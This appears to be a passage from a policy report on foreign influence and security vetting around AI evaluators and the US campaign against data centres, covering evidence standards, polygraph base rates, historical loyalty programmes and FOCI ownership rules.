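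Joint letters are the easiest to misuse, because busy groups often agree to sign before they have seen the final text. Suppose Northmere approves a letter calling for independent tests of all frontier models, and the secretary later changes "all frontier models" to "all American frontier models". Sixty groups would have endorsed a demand that exempts the sponsor's developers. The secretary could prevent this by sending every signatory the final wording with the changes marked and giving them a day to withdraw. This would sometimes make the coalition miss a deadline, and a legislature may not consider a late letter.

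## Telling foreign control of a movement from amplification

A movement is harder to judge than a single front organisation because it may contain hundreds of groups, and a foreign state might control one, pay another and have no contact with the rest. Accusers often treat evidence that a state likes a cause as proof that the state controls the movement.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

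Someone who says that a foreign state is behind a movement could mean any of five things.

| Claim about the state | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It favours the cause | Official statements, or an obvious benefit to the state |
| It spreads the cause's messages | Items in state media, or fake accounts that investigators can trace to the state |
| It funds groups in the movement | Payments from the state itself, and not just from someone who admires it |
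| It directs those groups | Instructions, reports back to officials, or a say over leaders and policy |
| It changed the outcome | A comparison with what would probably have happened otherwise |

Claims that a state amplified, funded or directed a movement, or changed an outcome, each need their own evidence. A state can spread a message without contacting the people who wrote it. It can also fund a group that still makes many of its own decisions, as the CIA did with the National Student Association. A state could direct a group that achieves nothing, or change the result of a close vote with a broadcast and never pay anyone.

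### Why shared slogans prove little

A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two explanations. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is right. A ratio near 1 means the evidence fits both about equally well and should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose a group campaigns against a data centre, and an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that China directs it, or odds of 1 to 19. The group says that the data centre will raise electricity bills, and Chinese state media say the same. A group under Chinese direction might say this 95% of the time, but a group of worried residents might say it 90% of the time, because residents worry about bills. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06, so the odds become 1.06 to 19 and the probability rises from 5% to 5.3%. Five shared slogans would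 raise it to about 6.5% if each were independent evidence, but they probably aren't, since people who worry about bills tend to worry about the power grid too.

For a shared interest the ratio is about 1, because China would gain from a delay whoever caused it.

Now suppose a leaked email shows a Chinese official sending the group a leaflet, which the group printed unchanged. Such an email might come to light 20% of the time if China directed the group, and 0.1% of the time if it did not, perhaps because someone had forged it. The ratio is 200, which raises the observer's probability from 5% to 91%. If no email comes to light, the probability falls only to about 4%.

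These figures are invented, but slogans would still be much weaker evidence than the email with most other reasonable figures. The ratio also depends on which two explanations the observer is comparing. A record of a Chinese government grant would be strong evidence that China funds the group, but it would hardly help decide whether China also gives the group orders, because the same record would exist either way.

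### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, drafted a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. It became the founding text of the nuclear freeze campaign. In November 1982 voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot.

President Reagan opposed the freeze. That October he told an audience of veterans in Ohio that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the campaign's sincere supporters. At a press conference in November he said there was no question that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement and keep it going. The White House cited magazine articles as evidence, including one in Reader's Digest.

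The House intelligence committee had heard from the FBI and the CIA that summer. In December its chairman, Edward Boland, said the hearings had provided no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement. In March 1983 the government released an FBI report to Congress that described Soviet attempts to influence the movement. Soviet officers had sought contacts among American activists. The Communist Party USA and the US Peace Council, an affiliate of the World Peace Council, had worked inside the movement and helped plan a huge rally in New York in June 1982. But the FBI did not believe that the Soviet Union had achieved a dominant role in the movement or directly controlled it.

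The Soviet government favoured a nuclear freeze and spread the campaign's messages. It also secretly funded the Communist Party USA, which followed Moscow closely. But the party was a small participant in a movement full of churches and town meetings, and controlling it did not give Moscow control of the others. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign. Supporting that claim required evidence about Forsberg and the other founders, and neither inquiry appears to have found any.

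The FBI's conclusion deserves more weight than a denial from the campaign. The FBI worked for the president who had made the accusation, and it knew the Communist Party well. Two brothers, Morris and Jack Childs, had carried Soviet money to the party until about 1980 as members who secretly worked for the FBI. If Moscow had run the freeze campaign through the party, the FBI would have had a good chance of noticing, though it could have missed an agent in some other group.

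In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a mutual nuclear freeze, but the American and Soviet governments never agreed on one. There is no good evidence that Soviet efforts changed the votes in Congress or in the states.

### The accusation against opponents of data centres

Critics of the campaign against American data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, make a similar accusation about China. Public opinion has turned against the centres quickly. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites a Heatmap poll from August 2025 in which registered voters split evenly on having a data centre built nearby. By the following May, 71% were against and 21% in favour.

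The most cited source for the accusation is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), written by the think tank's head of research, Sam Lyman. It alleges three "vectors of foreign influence". One is state media, mainly Chinese but also Russian. Another is a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. The last is money from the foundations of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker.

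Republicans in Congress took up the report within weeks. In June the chairman of the House energy committee and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to the FBI and the president's science advisers, asking about evidence that in their view "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns to block data centres. House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* names two sources for the allegations, the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a group called Power the Future. In July Representative Gooden's office (2026) cited the institute in a letter to the Justice Department. According to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), two other House chairmen also cited it in September when they asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate. These letters rely mostly on the same report, so they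 add little separate evidence.

### Posts and broadcasts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) provides the best evidence of covert activity. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for higher household bills. For one comic strip, they used a genuine regional newspaper's report on the prices a grid operator pays to secure generating capacity. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material beside links to real news stories.

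OpenAI thinks these operators worked for a private technology company whose clients were provincial governments in China. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, so the posts about data centres may have been one job among several. The other cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators used terms common in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

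Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread, because it stayed on one platform and had no noticeable reach beyond it. OpenAI had some reason to exaggerate the threat, since it depends on data centres and accounts linked to the second cluster had spread false claims about how it handles user data. That makes its report that the operation failed more believable. However, OpenAI could only see operators who used its own product.

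In August X said it had found about 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* points out that X's examples included illustrations from OpenAI's June report, so the two companies had probably found parts of the same operation. X did not say what the other accounts posted.

Alethea, a Washington company that tracks online threats, looked more widely at foreign activity in the first half of 2026, covering Chinese and Iranian media and pro-Kremlin accounts that blamed data centres for higher bills. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found that nearly every example translated or reposted American journalism and research, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea did not dispute this and said foreign actors often do not need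 to invent anything. It also told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", although it had warned in the analysis that such activity could eventually lead to stalled permits.

State media are easier to attribute, since they publish under their own names. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites a 2025 video by CGTN, China's international broadcaster, that blamed data centres for higher energy prices, and points out that China subsidises up to half of its own AI data centres' energy costs. This double standard is good evidence that China would like American construction to slow down, but not that Americans were listening. Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”* reports that one Chinese video the institute cited had only about 1,200 views. It also quotes Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University,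 as not seeing "a particular focus" on data centres in Chinese state media.

### The Singham network and foreign donors

Singham's network is more serious than the cartoons because it involves real organisations and a lot of money. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, citing Fox News, says he gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that groups in the network shared staff and offices and closely followed Chinese government positions. Tricontinental, a research institute that Singham funds, criticised American restrictions on semiconductors in 2021, a year before the United States limited exports of AI chips. This might reflect alignment with Beijing, but a Marxist institute would probably oppose American trade restrictions without being asked.

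To show that the money comes from Beijing, the Bitcoin Policy Institute relies on a 2024 case against NewsClick, an Indian news outlet in the network. Delhi police called the Chinese government its "ultimate paymaster". The report's conclusion treats this accusation as a judicial finding, although the document it cites is a police charge sheet. When the institute published its report in May, American prosecutors had not charged any group in the network with failing to register as a foreign agent. Gooden's letter cites a Fox News report that a grand jury began looking into Singham's funding in June, and in July a House committee subpoenaed groups he funds.

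The network is linked to local campaigns mainly through the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist-Leninist party. RedState reports that Eugene Puryear co-founded both the PSL and BreakThrough News, which Singham funds, and that BreakThrough's editor-in-chief sits on the PSL's central committee. These overlaps are reasonable evidence of close ties, but the PSL does not disclose its donors, so the public does not know whether Singham pays for any of its work.

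The full accusation requires that Beijing directs Singham, that Singham steers the party, that the party shapes the local campaigns, and that the campaigns change decisions. If each of these has a 60% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 13%. As of mid-November 2026, no American agency appears to have published a finding that China directs the party or any campaign against data centres.

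The money from Wyss and Parker would not show state control even if every detail reported about it were right, because neither man is a government. The Wyss Foundation's published list of grants for 2024 includes about $1.3 million for the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In 2025, Americans for Financial Reform was one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter calling for a national moratorium on new data centres. The foundation says it did not make grants to oppose data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute considers it suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed such a moratorium 107 days after the letter. But the letter was an open joint campaign, and American lobbyists routinely ask legislators for bills.

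### Whether foreign influence changed decisions

In a second report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute mapped 21 PSL campaigns in 14 states. The institute says the campaigns contributed to ten local moratoriums, a permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects, and that they delayed, reduced or blocked about $23.6 billion of proposed investment. Lyman repeated these figures to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in September.

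The strongest example is probably in Landover, Maryland, where Taylor Frazier McCollum started a petition against a $5 billion data centre in June 2025. RedState's *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026) reports that the petition had 180 signatures before the PSL promoted it in a video and later passed 20,000. The county approved a two-year pause on certain data centre applications in July 2026. McCollum told a local television station that the video had helped and that she had received no money from groups connected to China. The video may well have made a difference, but that does not show that Beijing had any part in the PSL's decision to make it.

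Popular Information counts more than 500 jurisdictions that have banned or restricted data centres, and the PSL had helped to organise in 11 of them, or about 2%. Opposition also extends well beyond the left. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* cites a September Pew Research Center poll in which 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their community. Rising electricity prices are a much likelier explanation for this than a Marxist party's videos. Masley also thinks foreign influence has had a negligible effect, even though he describes himself as pro-market and considers much of the hostility to new building misguided.

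Supporters of the accusation can fairly reply that a few large projects matter more than hundreds of small jurisdictions. But $23.6 billion is the value of the projects affected, and nobody has worked out how much of that the party was responsible for. If ten groups fought the same $5 billion project, each could claim the full $5 billion.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told the September hearing that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American activist or university, and instead cultivates relationships and offers access, data or money, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. If he is right, a lack of written orders does not clear a group, but accusers then need some other test, such as whether the group changed its position after it gained or lost a benefit from China. None of the published reports seems to have applied this test to the groups that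 oppose data centres.

Lyman himself accepts that many Americans have genuine concerns about data centres, and told the subcommittee that "two things can be true at once". Some politicians have gone much further, including Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who called opposition to data centres a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation). There is good public evidence that people in China have covertly spread messages against data centres, but weak evidence that China has directed the movement or changed many decisions.

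### What each side has to gain

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality, is the lead investor in the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah. After hundreds of people protested against it, he said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and according to Richards he now faces a defamation lawsuit. An accusation like his is very weak evidence of foreign control, because a developer has a reason to make it whether or not it is true.

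Other accusers also have interests in the industry. Lyman used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, which builds and runs data centres and sponsored the Bitcoin Policy Institute's 2026 summit. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* describes how Build American AI, a group linked to executives at OpenAI and Palantir, pays influencers to promote AI and "stoke fears about China". Union members who would build the data centres want the work.

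Opponents of data centres have their own reasons to play down foreign involvement. Most would not want the public to identify a local argument about water and electricity with a Marxist-Leninist party that has ties to Singham's network. The party can gain members and attention from a popular cause. Democrats can use the subject against the president. At the September hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny but wanted Congress to examine Trump's foreign business relationships too.

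### The April 2026 Senate panel

Most local opposition to data centres concerns bills, water and land. Some critics say that China has also promoted the separate claim that advanced AI could be catastrophically dangerous.

Their main example is a public discussion on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders hosted at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs a government expert committee on AI, and is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. He called the idea of an AI race between the US and China "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" in which they could cooperate.

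The Bitcoin Policy Institute described the event as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. Bitcoin Policy Hour's *How China Hijacked Bernie & AOC's War on AI* (2026), an episode of the institute's podcast, said that the two Chinese speakers "worked for the Chinese government". Popular Information replied that both men have appeared on Time magazine's lists of influential people in AI, and that the other speakers were American and Canadian professors. Sanders had also introduced his moratorium bill a month earlier, so the panel cannot have prompted it. The institute shows that the two men had made similar arguments in Chinese state media for years, but not that anyone in Beijing arranged the invitation.

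Their open affiliations still matter. Xue is unlikely to contradict his government on a major policy while speaking in Washington, so an audience should be careful about relying on him for an account of China's intentions. Beijing could also use someone in his position to deliver a message. But neither his title nor his call for cooperation shows whether officials approved his remarks, because he might have called for cooperation on instructions or because he believed in it. A proposal that went against Beijing's interests, such as foreign inspections of Chinese developers, would be better evidence that he was speaking for himself.

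Xue's affiliation has even less bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Researchers can test a model's ability to help with a cyberattack without knowing what China's government thinks about AI. Many people with no connection to China are also worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent potentially catastrophic consequences. The Bitcoin Policy Institute itself accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety. If they do, American negotiators will need to talk to Chinese experts, many of whom will advise their government.

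If Northmere invited Xue to a conference, it could print his State Council role beside his name, ask him whether anyone had reviewed his speech, and let the audience judge his answer.

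## Vetting staff, and the arithmetic of rare spies

Northmere can ask an invited speaker about his ties to a government, but an agent who applies for a job there will hide such ties. Vetting is the investigation an employer carries out, or asks the state to carry out, before trusting someone with sensitive work. It catches some agents, but when agents are rare, the honest people it casts suspicion on far outnumber the agents it catches.

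### What vetting involves and who can do it

Basic vetting checks applicants' identity, qualifications, past jobs and criminal records. For more sensitive posts, a government may also interview applicants and people who know them, and check the applicants' finances for heavy debts or unexplained money. Some agencies keep checking after they hire someone, for example through automatic alerts about arrests. Several American agencies also use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions and judges whether the answers are lies.

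Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can use their government's clearance system, which draws on police and intelligence files. METR and Apollo Research cannot search those files. They can check identities and references themselves or pay investigators to look further, but the law in California, where METR has its office, complicates paid investigations. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer there who commissions an investigator's report must tell the applicant in writing what it covers, get written consent and offer the right to request a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a candidate should not see that kind of assessment. A campaign coalition run by volunteers will rarely do more than check references.

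In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told American defence and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, and listed personnel vetting as one form of help. Just Security suggests that the government could keep its secret information and give the company only a recommendation about access. The same arrangement would give METR a much better check than it could afford, but it would also let the government influence who evaluates American models, for reasons METR could not examine.

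### Why most people who fail are innocent

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review, describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set the polygraph to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 16%, also fail. About 1 in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

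chance that a flagged person is an agent = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The base rate b is the share of staff who are agents. The test flags a share s of the agents and a share f of the honest staff. In the council's example, b is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16, so the share of flagged staff who are agents is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%. Honest staff outnumber agents by 999 to 1, so the test flags far more of them than agents, even though it flags a much smaller share of them.

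Examiners can set the test to flag fewer people. In the council's example, it then fails only 39 loyal employees, but it also passes 8 of the 10 spies. This version classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly, whereas a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

Suppose Northmere grows to 100 staff, one of whom is an agent. The base rate is then 1%, ten times the rate in the council's example.

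| Staff and setting | Agents caught | Honest staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 staff, 10 agents, sensitive test | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 staff, 10 agents, strict test | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
| 100 staff, 1 agent, sensitive test | 0.8 on average | 16 | 4.8% |
| 100 staff, 1 agent, strict test | 0.2 on average | 0.4 on average | 34% |

With the sensitive test, Northmere's director would have about 17 names and no way to tell which, if any, was the agent's. The strict test looks much better in the last column, but more than half the time it would flag nobody, and the director might wrongly conclude that Northmere was safe. Northmere also cannot know whether it has an agent. At the council's rate of 1 in 1,000, about nine in ten organisations of this size would have none, and the sensitive test would still flag 16 people at each.

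In its example, the council assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, instead of open-ended questions about a whole career. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), a summary for general readers, adds that none of the spies in the example tries to beat the test, though a trained officer probably would.

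The errors may also affect some people more than others. The council cites evidence that truthful people can react in ways that look deceptive if they belong to a stigmatised group or others already suspect them. A Chinese researcher at an American evaluator might therefore be more likely to fail than an equally honest American colleague.

Bayes' rule applies to every kind of vetting, but some false alarms are easier to clear up than others. If a financial review finds an unexplained $30,000 in an engineer's account, he may be able to produce a will showing that he inherited the money. A failed polygraph leaves nothing comparable to check. Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, as the council points out, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive, and there is none for people who fail a polygraph.

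Combining checks could help. If everyone flagged by the sensitive test at Northmere took a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors were independent, the number of honest people under suspicion would fall from 16 to between two and three, but the chance of catching the agent would fall from 80% to 64%. Independence is doubtful, however, because someone who gets nervous under questioning may well fail both tests. The council found no serious research on combined screening.

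### Spies who passed, and the value of deterrence

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. While earning a government salary, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, so a prompt review of his finances might have exposed him years before his arrest in 1994. Such a review would have been little use against Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction and took almost no money. She was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994, and the FBI arrested her in 2001.

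These two cases show that a determined spy can pass vetting, but not how often. Spies who are rejected when they apply seldom become well known, and some never apply because they expect to fail.

Defenders of vetting rely most on that last group. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening, though poor at detecting spies, probably has some value in deterring them and prompting confessions. Vetting can also make a foreign service spend more. If each candidate has an 80% chance of failing, the service must send five on average to place one, which could be prohibitively expensive if officers take as long to prepare as Cherkasov did. If the chance of failing is 20%, the average is only 1.25.

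But the polygraph deters people only as long as they believe it works. The council warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax their other security measures and lose skilled people. The Congressional Research Service (2007) records that the US Energy Department cut a planned polygraph programme from 3,000 employees to 800 after some staff at its weapons laboratories objected.

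Vetting at hiring also cannot catch someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruits later. Only continued checks, or a colleague who notices a change, would have much chance of catching them.

### The loyalty programme for Americans at the UN

In 1952 a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communist ties. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed a number of them. On 9 January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which required a loyalty check on every American whom the UN employed or was considering hiring. The programme soon covered more than 3,000 people.

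The First Circuit's *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984) reprints the order in its later form. The secretary-general sent each name to the State Department. For minor posts of up to six months, officials searched only the department's own files. For other posts, the government's personnel office also checked the files of the FBI and other agencies. If anything "derogatory" turned up, the FBI carried out a full investigation. A loyalty board then considered whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person", and the State Department passed the board's opinion to the UN. The board could send the UN damaging information before the employee had a hearing.

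Some of the staff Lie had dismissed appealed to the UN's administrative tribunal. In 1953 it awarded 11 of them compensation totalling about $180,000. The United States opposed payment. In July 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to honour the awards.

The loyalty programme survived for another three decades. David Ozonoff, a doctor, had gone through a full FBI investigation in 1970 to write a monograph for the World Health Organization (WHO), and needed another check to work there again. In his case, the First Circuit ruled in 1984 that the order's list of suspicious activities, which included "advocacy of revolution", was so broad that it would discourage lawful political speech. That ruling covered only applicants to the WHO. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania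 found that the government could not lawfully enforce any part of the order. The court also issued an injunction, according to Roy's *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*.

William Hinton, who brought the second case, had written several books on China and advised a UN agricultural project in Inner Mongolia. Under a programme meant to protect the UN from disloyal Americans, the US government cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982, then took about twenty months over his next application without explaining why. The UN agency would not hire him without a clearance, so he returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government.

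The programme was also poorly targeted. It investigated only Americans, so it did nothing about the Soviet officials who later worried the Senate intelligence committee. It applied to all American staff whatever their duties, and the judge in Hinton's case criticised the government for making no effort to identify the posts that mattered. The government could perhaps have defended a check limited to the few people with access to sensitive files.

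A similar programme for AI evaluators could easily penalise opinions too. Some American politicians already treat opposition to data centres as a sign of Chinese influence. An official who defines loyalty loosely might likewise suspect an evaluator who had argued for slower AI development or for cooperation with China.

### NIST's limits on foreign researchers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, which tried to restrict foreign researchers in early 2026. NIST never published the rules. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported in February that foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would be limited to two years of laboratory access, with a possible third, and that the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to personally approve every agreement.

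NIST planned to review researchers by country. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela would be reviewed first, in late March. Those from "medium-risk" countries would follow in the autumn, and Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders by the end of the year. Scientists understood that the rules covered even permanent US residents, and that time already spent at NIST would count towards the time limit.

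A NIST spokesman said in February that the changes were meant to make the programme for foreign associates support NIST's mission, add value and minimise "risk to the nation". The concern is reasonable. GAO, the congressional audit office, had noted in a review of NIST's research security that countries of concern have sought information through joint research. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accepted the need to protect sensitive work, but argued that the rumoured rules went far beyond GAO's recommendations.

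Scientists objected mainly that the limits would end useful work. A doctorate at NIST takes five to seven years, so a student limited to three years could not finish one. One senior scientist said managers had advised colleagues to hire an American, have a foreign researcher train him, and then get rid of the foreigner. The head of a quantum technology company announced that the company would leave Colorado because it could no longer rely on NIST's facilities.

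On 6 March Burkhardt told staff by email that there was no ban on any nationality and no cap on how long an associate could stay. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST had still not restored some of the contracts it had shortened, and that some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. Burkhardt also wrote that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so the limits could return.

A senator said more than 500 researchers were at risk of expulsion. Suppose 1 in 100 of them was an agent, which is ten times the rate in the National Research Council's example. Expelling 500 people would remove five agents and 495 honest scientists. It would not remove an agent with an American passport, such as Ames or Montes. The first round of reviews would not have covered Cherkasov either, who posed as a Brazilian.

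The published accounts mostly concern physicists, but a similar rule would probably hurt AI evaluation more, because evaluators recruit from the same small international pool as developers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Losing a postdoctoral researcher may delay a physics laboratory's experiment, but an evaluator that loses its only specialist in biological risk may miss a dangerous capability in a model released the next month.

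### Screening by nationality, affiliation or access

Nationality is easy to check and hard to dispute, which may be why governments keep relying on it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June. As written, the order would also have required a licence to give access to a British tester at the UK institute, one of the few bodies with the skills to find the models' weaknesses.

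The US National Science Foundation (NSF) screens by affiliation. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* describes a July 2026 policy that bars the use of NSF grants for research with organisations on certain government lists. A researcher can at least give up such a tie, but an agent can do the same or never have the tie on paper. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research groups were still asking NSF in December to revise its security policies.

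Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees of an AI developer would need only an immigration status check and a search of official watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also face questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would need something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

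This approach would have spared most of the people whom the UN loyalty programme investigated, and it would examine Americans as well as foreigners. Nationality would still matter. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and phones her parents there every week will face more questions than a colleague from Ohio, through no fault of her own. American export law also treats showing certain technical information to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. For military information, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects that developers may have to exclude even thoroughly vetted Chinese nationals from some weapons tests.

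The Federation of American Scientists argues that a researcher whom the government turns away on security grounds still has their idea, and has more reason to look for foreign money. This probably applies to few people, but Hinton's case shows that it can happen without bad intent. The White House has also moved somewhat towards openness. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, reports that an August strategy favours attracting "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security, although the previous year's strategy said that foreign talent undercuts American workers.

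Screening by access saves less effort at an evaluator than at a developer. Thousands of a developer's employees may never touch an unreleased model, but Northmere's engineers spend most of their time testing such models, so nearly all of them would need the deeper check. Northmere could reduce that number by limiting each engineer to the models he is testing and assigning some staff only to public models. It could then hire a promising researcher at once, start her on public models, and finish the slower checks before she sees anything a foreign service would want.

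## Rules on who may own and accredit an evaluator

Northmere could vet every engineer and still serve a foreign state if that state controlled the organisation itself. The US government already checks for foreign control when it decides who may hold military secrets, inspect defence contractors' computers or test phones. Most of the new AI laws address only whether an evaluator depends on the companies it examines.

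### How a state could control an evaluator

An owner has the most direct power over an evaluator, because it can appoint directors, set the budget and close a team that causes trouble. Northmere is a non-profit with no shareholders, but it could set up a company to sell its tests, and a foreign state's investment fund could buy 30% of the shares. The fund might then get a board seat, and its director could learn which models are due for testing.

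A lender can influence an evaluator without owning shares in it. If a state-owned bank had lent Northmere $5 million and could demand repayment at a month's notice, Northmere's director might think about the loan while editing a report on models from the bank's home country, even if the bank never mentioned the report. A client that provided half of Northmere's income would have similar influence, and the contract could look like ordinary business.

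A host government can pressure an evaluator without any financial tie to it, for example by withdrawing its licence or threatening an employee. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese security laws force companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies, so no firm under Chinese jurisdiction can credibly show that it is independent. Many such firms may never receive a request from an intelligence agency, but a foreign customer cannot reliably tell which ones have.

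Ownership is the easiest of these ties to check because companies keep records of their shareholders. But a rule that covered only shareholdings would leave out an evaluator's ties to its bank, its clients and its host government.

### The FOCI test and its remedies

The US government uses a broader test for companies that want access to classified information. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has been used, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract.

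The company has to complete Standard Form 328. It must disclose any foreign person who owns 5% or more of a class of its shares, any directors or senior managers who are not US citizens, any directors who hold posts with foreign organisations, and any foreign debts and contracts. It must also say if one foreign source provides at least 5% of its revenue, or if foreign sources together provide at least 30%. The form would therefore cover Northmere's lender and main client as well as the investment fund.

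A "yes" on the form does not automatically disqualify the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) considers how sensitive the information is, whether a foreign government is involved and whether the foreign investor's country has a record of spying on American targets. It can accept one of several remedies, which are stricter for investors with more power.

| Remedy | When it applies | What the foreign investor keeps |
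|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot appoint a director | Its shares, while the board formally shuts it out of classified work |
| Security control agreement | The investor can appoint a director but does not control the company | Its board seat, alongside at least one government-approved outside director |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | A minority voice on the board; the most sensitive information may need separate approval |
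| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | The profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale; cleared US citizens vote its shares |

If the foreign fund owned 8% of Northmere's company and had no right to a board seat, a resolution would probably be enough. With 30% and a seat, the company would need a security control agreement. With 80%, it would need a special security agreement or a proxy agreement, which are both stricter. The choice between them would matter a great deal to an evaluator, because the fund's directors could still argue for spending less on testing one country's models under a special security agreement, while a proxy agreement would keep them off the board.

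FOCI remedies mainly keep secrets from an owner, so they would protect Northmere better against theft than against a false pass. They are also expensive for a small organisation, which has to pay the outside directors and go through regular government reviews. Northmere might find it cheaper to refuse the fund's money. The system covers only companies that need access to classified information, so it excludes an evaluator that handles only a developer's trade secrets.

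### Assessors in the Defense Department's cybersecurity programme

The Defense Department has extended the FOCI test to private inspectors. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, many contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information need a certificate from an outside assessor. The assessor learns where a contractor's defences are weak, as METR has learned where AI developers' defences are weak.

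The programme's rules took effect in December 2024. A company that wants to become an assessor must submit Standard Form 328 for DCSA to review, and it is barred if the department's programme office finds its foreign ties disqualifying. An approved assessor must report any change to its answers on the form within 15 business days. The private body that accredits assessors must pass the same review, and its directors and staff undergo background investigations.

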